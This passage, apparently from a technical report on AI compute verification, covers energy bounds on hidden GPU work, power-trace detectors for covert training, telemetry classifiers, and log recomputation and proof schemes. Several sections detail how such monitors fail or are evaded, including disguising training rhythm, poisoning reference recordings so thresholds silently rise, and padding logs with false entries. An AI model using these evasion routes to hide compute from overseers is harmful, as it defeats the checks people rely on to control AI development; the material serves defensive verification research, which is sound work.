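| Recomputation at an observed clock speed | r_hi − r_lo falls from 1.09 to 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Hidden work resembles measured transformer blocks | r_cov rises from 0.51 to 2.53 pJ | 0.071 |
| Overhead of a card that is in use | Overhead gap falls from 41.2 to 31.3 W | 0.059 |
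| Overhead reported directly by a trusted sensor | Overhead gap falls to about 8.5 W | 0.030 |

With recomputation, the verifier runs the declared work on its own hardware and measures how much energy that work uses, instead of allowing for the whole range. Some uncertainty remains because the verifier's chips differ a little from the operator's. When Kimpson, Baker and Graham repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. They assume a gap of 0.05 pJ per operation, which gives a β of 0.34. With a gap of 0.2 pJ, which they suggest for chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54.

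The verifier's software also has to match the operator's. If the operator's program used 5.5% less energy than the verifier's, as in the B200 comparison by Liu and colleagues, an operation that uses 2 pJ in the verifier's program would use 0.11 pJ less in the operator's. Putting that difference into the A100 formula gives a β of about 0.43. Even with a perfect match, β would be 0.26, all of it from overhead.

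Not knowing the clock speed is a bigger obstacle for the verifier. The operator can then run the declared work at a lower voltage than the verifier did, which widens the gap from a few per cent to a factor of about 1.5. β then stays at about 1, so recomputing the work barely helps the verifier.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham describe three ways to learn the clock speed. The chip could report it with a cryptographic guarantee, the data centre could lock it by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could measure it from the chip's electromagnetic emissions. They judge that none of these is deployable today, so no verifier can yet claim 0.34 or any of the lower figures in the table. A company checking its own staff may be closer to being able to, since it can order its clocks locked. But engineers with administrator rights could probably unlock them, so the company would need a way to detect this.

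**Transformer blocks.** The figure of 0.51 pJ comes from multiplying zeros, which takes little energy but does no useful work. To get a more realistic figure, the researchers ran real text through one transformer block, one of the many layers in a language model. They took the block from Pythia-6.9B, an open model, and converted it to 8-bit numbers. Each added operation used 2.54 pJ in one configuration and 3.21 pJ in another. At the lower confidence limit of 2.53 pJ, the same saved energy can power only a fifth as many hidden operations, and β falls to 0.071.

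This is the largest reduction in the table, and it is based on two configurations of one layer. Kimpson, Baker and Graham call it a case study and do not claim that all useful computing takes this much energy. The result is quite sensitive to the energy per operation. If an operator could do useful work at 1 pJ per operation, the formula would give about 0.18.

**Overhead.** The lowest overhead reading came from a card that had not yet loaded any program, a state that a card busy with declared and hidden work can't be in. Excluding the readings that don't apply to a busy card narrows the gap to 31.3 W and lowers β to 0.059. Overhead accounts for about 70% of the remaining gap. A trusted sensor that measured overhead directly (also hypothetical) would narrow the gap to the meter's tolerance, about 8.5 W, and lower β to 0.030.

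The researchers also consider the case where the verifier knows that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers. They reason that someone stealing capacity to train a frontier model would almost certainly need 16-bit numbers. With recomputation at an observed clock speed, β is then 0.23 instead of 0.34.

### Where the bound is cautious and where it may be too low

Kimpson, Baker and Graham call their bound on hidden computation conservative because it may be higher than the hardware allows. It assumes that the declared and hidden work both use as little energy as possible while overhead is at its lowest. Nobody has shown that a single schedule can meet all these conditions at once. For security, an overestimate is the safer error because a verifier would rather overestimate what could be hidden than underestimate it.

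The published peak speeds are also generous. The researchers' own programs reached 246.9 trillion 16-bit and 307.7 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which makes γ only 1.25. With those speeds, the worst case falls from 1.16 to 0.91 times the 16-bit speed. Because the 16-bit speed is lower too, the hidden work falls by a larger proportion, from about 361 trillion operations per second to about 224 trillion. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, which is a good reason to keep the published peaks in the bound.

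But the bound could be too low if the measured ranges are too narrow. The A100 ran at a nearly constant clock speed, while a real operator could choose the speed. Suppose a slower clock cut the energy used by the least energy-intensive declared operations by a factor of 1.5 and changed nothing else. The worst case would rise from 1.16 to about 1.28. Hidden operations might also use less energy, which would raise it further, although the GPU could run fewer of them in the same time at a slower clock.

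All the measurements come from one GPU model, and the figure of 1.16 doesn't allow for hidden work in formats smaller than 8-bit, which can run faster still. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) measured Nvidia's Blackwell chips at about 1,930 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and 7,700 trillion with 4-bit numbers. For hidden 4-bit work on a Blackwell chip, γ would therefore be about 4, and β* would be 1.56 if everything else stayed as on the A100. The energy costs would differ too, so the 1.56 indicates only the direction of the change.

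The energy readings came from the GPU's own counter, whereas a verifier would use a meter outside the chip. Nvidia publishes no accuracy figure for that counter on the A100, and the 5% tolerance comes from the documentation for much older chips. An outside meter also measures power-supply losses and cooling, which widens the overhead gap. The lowest figures in the table are the most sensitive to added uncertainty. An extra 10 W of uncertainty would add only about 0.03 to the headline figure of 1.16, but it would raise the figure of 0.059 by about a fifth.

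There is also no formula yet for a whole data centre. The 2–3% spread between a handful of A100s may not hold across a large fleet. Gregersen and colleagues saw power shift by up to 10 W when they moved the same test to another A100. *PRISM* (2025) reports that the time taken by a matrix multiplication varied by between 1.64% and 14.04% across more than 20,000 production GPUs. These figures are for time, not energy, but they suggest that chips differ more than a small sample shows.

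Sharing a meter between chips makes more hidden computation possible, because uncertainty about a busy chip's energy use can hide work on an idle one. Suppose one A100 has a declared utilisation of 84% and another has no declared work. If each has its own meter, the formula allows 0.32 of a machine of hidden work on the first and 0.26 on the second, or 0.58 in total. If they share a meter, the total rises to about 2.3. Metering each server separately therefore limits hidden work much more than the small gain in accuracy would suggest.

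A real facility also has mixed chips, mixed number formats and shared cooling, and the operator decides how to spread the declared work across them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham leave the bound for such a facility as an open question.

They also use only the total energy over a period. The shape of the power trace may contain more information, since real chips can't change their power arbitrarily fast. So far, researchers have mostly used it to determine what kind of computation ran, as in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, not how much.

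### Which results carry over to hidden inference

The formula does not depend on what the hidden work is for, so it and the figures of 0.41 and 1.16 apply to inference as well as to training. The 16-bit case does not apply to inference, because companies routinely serve models in 8-bit or smaller formats, even though training a frontier model may need 16-bit numbers. A verifier looking for hidden inference therefore has to allow for the faster format and the larger β.

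The transformer-block measurement is the closest to hidden inference, because inference consists of running text forward through trained layers. It probably resembles prefill more than decode.

Decode can use far more energy per operation because the chip has to fetch weights from memory, which takes roughly 105 pJ per byte according to Karfakis and colleagues. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and the chip uses it for about two operations per token. Fetching the weights alone therefore takes about 105 pJ per operation with a single request at a time, roughly 40 times the transformer-block figure, and about 3.3 pJ with 32 requests in the batch. A secret copy with a handful of users would get much less computation out of the saved energy than β allows, while one that read long documents or ran many agents at once could come closer to the bound.

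Operations are also an awkward unit for measuring decode. The A100's matrix circuits work on blocks of fixed size, and when a batch is too small to fill a block, the chip fills the rest with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that small batches can make the chip execute up to 64 times as many matrix operations as the model needs. β counts the operations the chip executes, so only a small part of a hidden decoding workload measured this way might be useful computation. Anyone converting β into tokens would have to correct for this.

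Hidden computation is harder to rule out when the declared work is inference. The range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ comes from large matrix multiplications, which keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. In decode, fetching weights takes four times as much energy per operation at a batch size of 32 as at 128. A verifier who doesn't know the batch sizes would have to accept a much wider range, which would leave the operator more energy for hidden computation. Recomputation can narrow the range, but only if it reproduces the batches as well as the requests.

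The time limit gives little protection here either. Based on the estimate from its published traffic, DeepSeek's public service used roughly a tenth of its chips' arithmetic capacity. At h = 0.1 and γ = 2, the time limit allows 1.8 machines' worth of hidden computation, so the verifier depends entirely on the energy limit.

Even at the lowest figures in the table, a power reading may miss hidden use by a small group. In the invented cluster of 1,000 accelerators, the engineers' copy uses the equivalent of 17 chips around the clock. If all the chips were A100s and the formula held across the cluster, a β of 0.030 would still allow hidden work equal to the full 16-bit capacity of 30 chips. The engineers' copy would exceed that only if it ran close to peak 8-bit speed all day, which inference rarely does.

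## Recognising unlogged work from power and telemetry patterns

The bound β in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* concerns the amount of computation, whatever its type. A meter that takes several readings a second also records when the power rose and fell. This pattern can reveal the type of work even when total energy use reveals little about the amount.

*From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that prefill drives a GPU to 80–90% of its rated maximum power and decode to 40–60%. A chip with a maximum of 700 W might therefore draw 600 W during prefill and 350 W during decode. If it spends half of each minute at each level, it uses 28,500 joules a minute, the same as a job that holds the chip at a steady 475 W. An energy balance can't distinguish the two jobs, but a graph of power against time would show the difference.

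The detectors that researchers have built on such patterns look for hidden training.

### The rhythm of training

When thousands of chips train one model together, they all compute at the same time and then exchange results, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. This cycle repeats roughly once a second. Because the drops happen simultaneously across the chips, a meter on the whole building can detect them. Inference servers are not synchronised in this way. Each one adds new requests to its batch and removes finished ones at every step, which blurs any regular pattern.

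Kimpson, Baker and Graham describe a detector for this rhythm in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. The rhythm wanders, because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every iteration for seconds or hours, so a test that looks for one fixed frequency soon loses it. Their detector, which uses a method from passive sonar, follows the rhythm as it moves:

1. It cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
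2. In each frame, it measures the strength of every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the median strength in that frame.
3. It picks one frequency per frame so that the total strength is as high as possible, after subtracting a penalty for each jump in frequency.
4. It raises an alarm if the average score exceeds a threshold that only 1% of honest five-minute periods exceed.

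The score is

V = (1/N) × max[ Σ Lⱼ(kⱼ) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames, kⱼ the frequency step chosen in frame j, Lⱼ its relative strength on a logarithmic scale, and λ the penalty per step.

The researchers tested the detector on simulated data centres in which one large job used 90% of the power available for AI work. It caught every training run whose power fluctuations varied in frequency by up to 0.4 cycles a second, and 96% at the largest variation tested. A fixed-frequency test caught 98% of runs with a constant frequency, but only 23% when the frequency varied by 0.4 cycles a second.

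Two meter readings a second are enough if each one averages over half a second or less. Averaging over a full second blends the high and low phases and reduces detection to 32%. Utility meters and ordinary rack meters are too slow, so the verifier would probably have to install faster meters.

An operator can try to disturb the rhythm to hide training. The researchers simulated eight ways of doing so, and most barely helped. The most effective hid training in 73% of five-minute windows, but in a small experiment, training this way took 93% more computing to reach the same result.

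A longer observation makes up for many of the missed windows. A day has 288 of them, and at a false-alarm rate of 1% an honest facility would trigger about three, so one flagged window means little. The researchers therefore combine the windows. For each one they work out p, the share of honest windows that score at least as high, and convert it to

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

They multiply these values together as the day goes on. A window with p = 0.01 multiplies the running product by five, while an ordinary one with p = 0.5 reduces it by about 30%. The test raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000, which limits the chance of ever accusing an honest facility to about one in 1,000. Of 200 simulated runs that used the most effective disguise, the test caught 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Waiting longer would catch few of the rest, because in nearly all of them the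 product doesn't tend to grow.

The simulated training follows published measurements, but the researchers had to build their own model of inference, and they gave it no steady rhythm, although real inference can have one. *LLM-PowerTrace* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports GPU power recorded every tenth of a second while the number of simultaneous requests stayed fixed. Requests that start together finish at similar times and are replaced by the next group, so the power pattern repeats with each group. If every answer took two seconds, the pattern would repeat at 0.5 Hz, which is within the range the detector searches. A bulk evaluation could therefore set off the alarm.

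At an AI company, a periodic pattern typical of training would often be legitimate, because the company trains models openly on the same site. The detector cannot identify which job produced the pattern.

### A check fitted only to declared work

Kimpson's study of a single H200 GPU uses a *signature check*, which learns what declared work looks like and flags everything else. The verifier therefore doesn't have to guess how someone might disguise training.

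Kimpson clamped a Rogowski coil around the GPU's supply cable and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The coil is a loop that senses changes in current without touching the wire. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time for a small language model with 168 million parameters. The check cuts the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers that don't depend on the overall size of the current, such as how the signal divides between low and high frequencies.

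An algorithm called an isolation forest then scores each window by repeatedly splitting the recorded windows at random. A window that ends up alone after only a few splits counts as unusual. The threshold is set so that 5% of windows in a separate recording of declared work exceed it. To avoid reacting to a single odd window, the monitor raises an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold, with each window starting a second after the last.

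On the test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared inference. The recording cut four more episodes short. The monitor detected all 188, although 47 began while an alarm was already on. The median detection delay was 3.0 seconds.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for 8.35 of those hours. Less than half an hour was decode and none was prefill. The monitor raised no alarms during decode, but the test was too short to rule out a true rate of about six an hour. Even at one alarm per 8.8 hours, monitoring each chip separately in the hypothetical cluster of 1,000 accelerators would give the security team about 2,700 false alarms a day.

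An alarm also shows only that the chip did something undeclared. When the GPU ran ordinary scientific computing tasks that weren't in the declaration, the monitor was correctly in alarm 99.8% of the time. The check therefore suits chips with a short, fixed list of tasks. Researchers at an AI company run new code every day, and the verifier would have to record each new kind of work before the monitor could accept it. A single recording session isn't enough. In a rough test, a reference from one session flagged 29% of the decode windows from other days.

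### Loud and silent failures

The reference consists of the recordings used to fit the isolation forest and the recordings used to set the threshold. Kimpson tested what happens when one or both sets are wrong.

If the verifier forgets to record idle time, the forest has no examples of an idle chip and treats one as highly unusual. In the test, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle time. Kimpson calls this a *loud* failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong.

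If idle time is missing from the first part but present in the second, idle windows still get very high scores, and the threshold rises from 0.629 to 0.786 to let them through. Hidden training then passes as well. This monitor failed silently, missing all 188 episodes but raising no alarms on declared work, so its record looked slightly better than that of the working monitor.

A dishonest operator can undermine detection by running training while the verifier makes the reference recordings. When training made up about 5% of the recordings used to set the threshold, detection of one hidden run fell from 100% to zero. Someone the verifier trusts therefore has to supervise the recordings and make sure the chip does only what the operator declares.

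The verifier can also run a *positive control* by running known training on the chip and checking that the monitor flags it. The monitor whose forest was fitted on data without idle time flagged only 0.17% of known training windows, so a single control would reveal the fault. But the monitor whose threshold was set using recordings that included training passed this test. It flagged more than 99% of the known training but missed the hidden run completely.

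The two kinds of training differ in how closely they resemble declared work. Training that runs alone on the chip scores well above even the raised threshold. The hidden run shared the chip with declared inference and scored only slightly above the original threshold, so a small rise in the threshold was enough to hide it. A positive control is informative only if it resembles declared work as closely as the hidden work would.

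### Classifiers trained on labelled work

The more common approach is to train a classifier on labelled examples of both permitted and forbidden work. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a current probe much like Kimpson's. Their classifier recognises training mainly by the step that updates the model's weights, when the current briefly becomes quieter because memory speed limits the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari instead used the chip's own telemetry, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed.

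| | Gargiulo and Kulp | *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | Supply current, about 10 million readings a second | Nine on-chip counters, one reading a second |
| Hardware | One H200 | Nine types of Nvidia GPU |
| Data | 930 recordings of ordinary work, 680 of disguised training | 1,404 runs, 421 of them disguised training |
| Overall accuracy | 97%, on models not used to train the classifier | 98.2% |
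| Detection of the hardest disguises, when new to the classifier | 48–88% | 43–87% |

Both classifiers do much worse on a disguise that wasn't in their training data. Gargiulo and Kulp raised their figure to 98–100% by adding a rule that checks for the brief dip during a weight update, but they designed the rule after finding out which disguise their classifier had done badly on.

The probe did not need to be so fast. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one in 256 readings, accuracy was still about 95%, because nearly all the useful signal lies at low frequencies. The probe's main advantage is that the verifier owns it. On-chip counters are free and already installed, but the operator could falsify their readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume tamper-resistant hardware that would prevent this, and a company worried about its own administrators would need something similar.

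A classifier can also mislabel permitted work that wasn't in its training data. Kimpson rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier and tested both on the new recordings. The version trained on disguised work caught all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of genuine prefill as training. The version trained without it mislabelled only 2.4% of prefill but missed one of the three hidden runs entirely. Both versions accepted decode, even though Gargiulo and Kulp's inference examples included none. A verifier couldn't have predicted these results from the published accuracy.

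### Unlogged inference among logged inference

All of these methods would probably fail to flag the engineers' second copy of the model, because the facility-level detector treats inference as innocent and the classifiers would correctly label the copy as inference. Logging a request doesn't change the arithmetic needed to answer it, so an unlogged request needn't leave a different pattern in the electrical current.

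The signature check is the most promising check because it can distinguish between kinds of inference. When Kimpson left prefill out of the reference, the monitor flagged every prefill window. With prefill included, it flagged one window in 170, although those windows were also used to fit the forest. But a reference for a working inference service has to include decode, prefill and idle time, and Kimpson found that one forest fitted to all three can accept all three. A secret copy of the model would also produce prefill, decode and idle time, so the same forest would probably accept it too.

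The overlap in scores is another reason for doubt. Windows of declared work scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and other undeclared work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest score in the hidden run that most resembled declared work was 0.658, only 0.017 above the top of the threshold's margin of error. The gap is this small even for training, which includes steps that inference never performs. If unlogged work used the same model and serving software as logged work, their scores would probably overlap almost completely.

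Some differences might remain, since a handful of engineers would send fewer requests at a time than the public does, and perhaps longer ones. But a normal service also has quiet hours and long prompts, so a verifier who recorded only its busiest hours would get false alarms every night. The check also ignores the overall size of the current, so it could miss a large increase in load that left the pattern unchanged.

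This is a prediction, because none of these experiments tried to hide unlogged inference among logged inference. A company could test it cheaply with a positive control, in which its security team starts an unlogged copy of the company's model, uses it for a few hours and checks whether any monitor reacts.

Patterns could be more useful if the unlogged model differed from the logged one. *Energon* (2025) reports a clear relationship between a GPU's power trace and the number of layers in the model it runs, so a much larger or smaller model might stand out. However, the researchers used a consumer GPU and let it cool to 28°C before each recording, and a busy server would produce a much noisier signal. The engineers in the example also use the same model as their colleagues, so model size would not help distinguish their unlogged work.

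It would be more practical to make the declaration specific to each chip and hour. If the scheduler record lists a chip as idle from two to five in the morning, the verifier can compare its current with a reference containing only idle time. Kimpson didn't test this, but a reference containing only decode rejected almost all idle time, so the reverse seems likely to work. A probe outside the chip would then show inference during hours listed as idle, even if an administrator had edited the scheduler record. A copy running inside a declared inference job would still go undetected.

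### Comparing the power trace with the log

When logged and unlogged requests run on the same model and the same chips, a verifier can detect the unlogged ones only by the extra work they add. Knowing when requests ran can make that measurement more precise. Wilkins and colleagues found that a GPU's power draw closely follows the number of requests it is handling, jumping when a request arrives and falling when one finishes. If the log records these times, a verifier can predict the power draw from moment to moment and look for a rise that no logged request explains.

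Wang and colleagues fitted a formula for making such predictions from a log. For one GPU, in simplified form, it is

P(t) = P(idle) + S × f(z), where f(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

S scales the increase above idle power, and z rises with the number of active requests, their length and the size of the model. With no active requests, the formula gives only the idle power. The function f levels off near 1, so each extra request adds less power once the chip is busy.

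The predicted average power was typically off by 2.7%, and by 1.3–6.1% on sets of measurements not used in the fitting. Wang and colleagues also replayed 27 samples of real, bursty traffic. The second-by-second correlation between predicted and measured power was typically 0.83, which leaves about 30% of the variance unexplained even with no hidden work. A small unexplained rise in power would be hard to distinguish from these ordinary errors.

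The energy use of mixture-of-experts models is harder to predict. Wilkins and colleagues predicted total energy to within 5% on average for ordinary models, but the error was about 11% for two mixture-of-experts models. They attribute the larger error to the routing of tokens inside such models, which changes power draw in ways that request times and token counts don't reflect.

These errors are large compared with the engineers' use. In the invented cluster, a 2.7% error in the energy for logged inference comes to 270 kWh a day, almost as much as the secret copy used.

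Adding up the power use of many servers hides the timing of individual requests. When Wilkins and colleagues simulated a hall of 240 servers, the standard deviation of power was 58% of the average for one server but 13% for the whole site. A single unlogged request might be visible on a quiet server with its own meter, but it would not be visible in the total for the building.

Unlogged requests may not raise a busy server's power use. Wang and colleagues found that once a GPU reaches its power limit, extra requests slow the answers without raising power use. Unlogged requests on such a server might therefore appear in the log as unexplained delays in answering logged requests. A verifier could compare the recorded response times with those from a test on an identical server, but network faults and ordinary software problems also cause delays.

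## Checking that the logged work was really done

An operator can shrink the residual by declaring work that the machines never did. If the example cluster's log also included 400 accelerator-hours a day of requests that nobody sent, its residual would fall from 400 to zero. Better meters wouldn't reveal this, because the measured total would be correct.

An operator can also exaggerate real work in the log, by recording more tokens than an answer contained or naming a large model when a smaller one wrote the answer. The work then takes less time than the verifier expects, and the operator can use the difference for hidden work. Pointless requests that are actually run don't free any time, because running them takes up the time they account for.

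### Drawing entries at random

The main defence is recomputation, and the verifier doesn't have to rerun the whole log:

1. The operator gives the verifier a hash of every entry, covering the prompt, the answer, the model version and the settings.
2. Only then does the verifier draw n entries at random.
3. The operator hands over the contents of those entries, and the verifier checks them against the hashes. A missing entry counts as a failure.
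4. The verifier reruns the entries on trusted hardware and compares the results with the logged ones within a tolerance.

The hashes come before the draw because an operator who knew which entries would be drawn would need to make only those entries true. Attaching a power meter during the same reruns provides the energy measurements that lower β.

If a fraction f of the entries is false, and a rerun always recognises a false one, the chance of finding at least one is

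P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 1% false entries, each draw misses with probability 0.99, and 300 draws all miss with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The verifier therefore finds at least one false entry about 95% of the time. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper on how rival states could check each other's data centres, gives these figures:

| Entries drawn | Chance of a find if 1% are false | Chance of a find if 0.1% are false |
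|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95.0% |

The size of the log doesn't appear in the formula, so a huge log needs no more checks than a small one. But a small percentage of a huge log is still a lot of requests. Cankaya considers a fleet that answers 17 billion requests a day, where about 11,000 checks that found nothing false would rule out a false share above 0.028% with 95% confidence. A share of 0.028% would still be almost 4.8 million false requests a day.

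The number of false entries is also the wrong measure for a compute balance, because entries differ so much in size. If the 400 invented hours are in 40 entries of ten hours each, in a log of a million entries, then f, the false share of entries, is 0.004%, and 300 draws have only about a 1.2% chance of finding one. The verifier can fix this by selecting entries with probability proportional to the accelerator-hours they claim. Financial auditors do something similar when they give every dollar, rather than every invoice, an equal chance of selection. The false share is then 400 of 14,400 logged hours, or 2.8%, and 107 draws are enough for a 95% chance of finding a false entry.

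If 300 draws weighted by accelerator-hours find nothing false, up to 1% of the logged hours could still be false, which is 144 hours a day in this log. After 3,000 such draws with nothing false, the limit falls to about 14 hours a day. The verifier has to add these possible false hours to the amount of hidden use that could fit within the residual.

An operator could hide model use by slightly exaggerating every log entry. This doesn't work for token counts, because the verifier can recount the tokens in the text. It could work for the computing time claimed per token, so the verifier should get that rate from its own timing tests and not from the log. The verifier should also check samples of the other declared work, for example by rerunning stretches of training from saved weights. These checks require access to prompts and weights.

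### Why honest reruns differ

Chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. With four significant digits, (1,000 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 1,000 because rounding removes each 0.4, while 1,000 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 1,001.

The order of the calculations depends on the type of chip, the software version, how the chips divide up the model and how many requests are in the batch. In mixture-of-experts models, other requests in the batch can also affect which parts of the model process a token. The differences in the results are usually tiny, but each new token depends on the ones before it, so a single changed token can change the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the same prompt 1,000 times and gave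 80 different answers, even though it always picked its most likely token.

A verifier can stop the differences from building up by giving the model the logged answer along with the prompt and comparing the calculations at each position. This is faster than generating the answer again because the model can process the whole text in prefill. Karvonen and colleagues put the usual speedup at three to five times. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reports checks up to 100 times faster than the original inference.

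### Setting the tolerance

TOPLOC checks an answer by comparing values from inside the model. As the model generates text, the server takes the 128 largest values from the last layer for every 32 tokens, since rounding affects large values least. It stores them in a 258-byte record, whereas storing all the values would take 262 kilobytes. The verifier recalculates the values and compares their exponents (a number's rough size) and mantissas (its digits). An answer fails if too many exponents differ, or if the mean or median difference between mantissas exceeds a limit.

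Ong and colleagues tested this method on thousands of answers from three fairly small models. It detected every change of model, prompt or number precision they tried and rejected no honest answers, even when the verifier used a different type of GPU. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that using a single threshold for all models makes it miss smaller changes such as *quantisation*, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits to save memory and time.

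They also describe a gap that matters more when reconciling compute use with logs. TOPLOC shows that the model would calculate these values when reading the text, but not that the model wrote it, so text from elsewhere would pass. Since reading takes much less time than writing, logging such text as the model's output could account for many hours that the chips never spent on it.

DiFR closes most of this gap by using the random numbers involved in writing. A model gives every possible next token i a score ℓᵢ, and the server picks the token with the highest value of

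zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where T is the temperature, a setting for how random the answers are, and gᵢ is a random number. A logged number called the *seed* determines all the gᵢ, so the verifier can reproduce them. It then calculates how far the logged token falls short of its own choice:

δ = z(verifier's token) − z(logged token)

If the tokens match, δ is zero. In the tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on trusted hardware.

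With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a 4-bit version of a model from the original with an AUC above 0.999. The AUC is the chance that a random sample from the altered model scores worse than a random honest one. A variant that compares compressed internal values needed only two tokens. But accepting more kinds of hardware requires a wider tolerance. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled honest runs from A100s and H200s, differences between the chips made a small change in sampling temperature hard to detect in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

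False alarms also add up across a sample. If the tolerance wrongly rejects 1% of honest entries, 300 honest entries will produce about three rejections, with a 95% chance of at least one. The verifier therefore needs a second, stricter check for rejected entries. Pooling the scores of many entries reduces false alarms, but it is better at detecting a problem that affects every answer, such as the use of a quantised model, than at detecting a few invented entries.

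Later work has tried other tolerances. *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far each actual run lies from an idealised run at full precision. The distances for honest runs should have a stable spread, and those for a substituted model should fall outside it.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reports worse results for inference. In its tests, errors in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, were too large for meaningful guarantees and left a gap that attackers could exploit, though reruns of training stayed well within tolerance. Ong and colleagues used the same format without trouble, probably because they compared only the largest values and tested ordinary substitutions rather than attacks designed to fit inside the tolerance.

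*Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) shows that a low error rate can be misleading. Its researchers inserted faults into matrix multiplications and ran a suite of tolerance-based checks. The summary listed no false positives or false negatives in 8,232 test cases, but four of the five kinds of fault in the final step of the calculation escaped every check, even when they corrupted every output value. The summary presumably counted only the faults that the checks should have caught.

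### Exact reruns and hidden requests in a batch

The check may not need a tolerance. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran unmodified serving software on rented Nvidia GPUs and got bit-identical results whenever five conditions stayed the same: the GPU model, the software, the number format, the way the chips shared the work and the batch size. Results also matched across different cards of the same model. Some programs for integer formats were exceptions, because their partial results arrive in an unpredictable order.

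Only the batch size changes while a service is running, so the log needs one extra number for each step of the model. A rerun then either passes or fails. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several GPU types on an ordinary processor, and checked it on a model with 4 billion parameters. The program is a proof of concept and is not built for speed.

Another approach is to have the servers add numbers in a fixed order. Cankaya cites a throughput loss of about 20% for one such system, though DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a compromise in which the server generates tokens at normal speed, then checks each group of them using fixed-order addition and redoes any that differ.

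Exact reruns can also reveal some unlogged work. In Cankaya's tests, a logged request's results depended on the number of other requests in its batch, but not on their content. If hidden requests shared the batch, a rerun at the declared size would usually fail to match. This could catch hidden requests on a server that also answers logged ones, which are hard to detect from power patterns. The log would have to include some of the model's internal numbers, because the tokens usually stay the same when the batch size changes. The check would still miss some hidden requests, because batches of four and five sometimes gave identical results, and batch size stopped affecting results in prefill above roughly 4,000 tokens. It would miss the engineers' copy entirely, because that copy runs in separate batches.

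### FlashProve

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check an answer without an error tolerance or a copy of the model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype, FlashProve. The provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that fixes the exact weights. For each request, it then produces a proof that the model with those weights generated the output tokens. The verifier checks the proof on an ordinary processor and learns nothing about the weights.

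The tests used Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active per token. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, takes these figures from the project's performance guide:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests |
| Speed on one H100, 24 requests at once | 111 tokens per second |
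| Speed on one H100, one request | 17 tokens per second |
| Longest request | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads |

*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving on eight H100s, and about 94 times at the heaviest load. The comparison isn't exact, because the proofs used 4-bit weights and the ordinary service used 8-bit numbers. Still, according to Ong and colleagues, earlier proof systems needed 100 to 10,000 times the original computation, often for far smaller models.

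The guarantee also depends on the software. The team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol accepts only valid statements, but Pogorelec reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs match exactly.

Proving also uses accelerators, so it counts as declared work in the balance. At 72 times the GPU time of the inference itself, proving all 14,000 daily hours of logged inference in the invented cluster would take about a million accelerator-hours a day, the full capacity of 42 such clusters. Proving a random 1% would take about 10,000 hours, far more than the residual it was meant to help explain. But one H100 could prove 300 requests of the maximum length, about 307,000 tokens, in 46 minutes. The verifier can compare the number of proofs with the hours booked for proving to check whether those hours include other work.

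FlashProve generates a proof for each request after the model has answered it. The proof therefore doesn't show which chips produced the answer or how long they took, so the verifier still has to convert tokens into hours of chip time.

A proof can take less computation if it checks only part of the work. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) have the server commit to a record of its intermediate calculations and then reveal randomly chosen paths through it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes but gives a weaker guarantee. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) applies sampled proofs to models with up to 70 billion parameters, and notes that a committed record can still contain false calculations outside the part the verifier checks.

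### Tasks for idle chips

The verifier can't check idle time by rerunning work, because an idle chip produces no output to compare. If the scheduler record lists the engineers' 400 hours as idle, the verifier has to test whether the chips really were idle. It can send a chip a task that should take a known time and see whether the answer comes back late.

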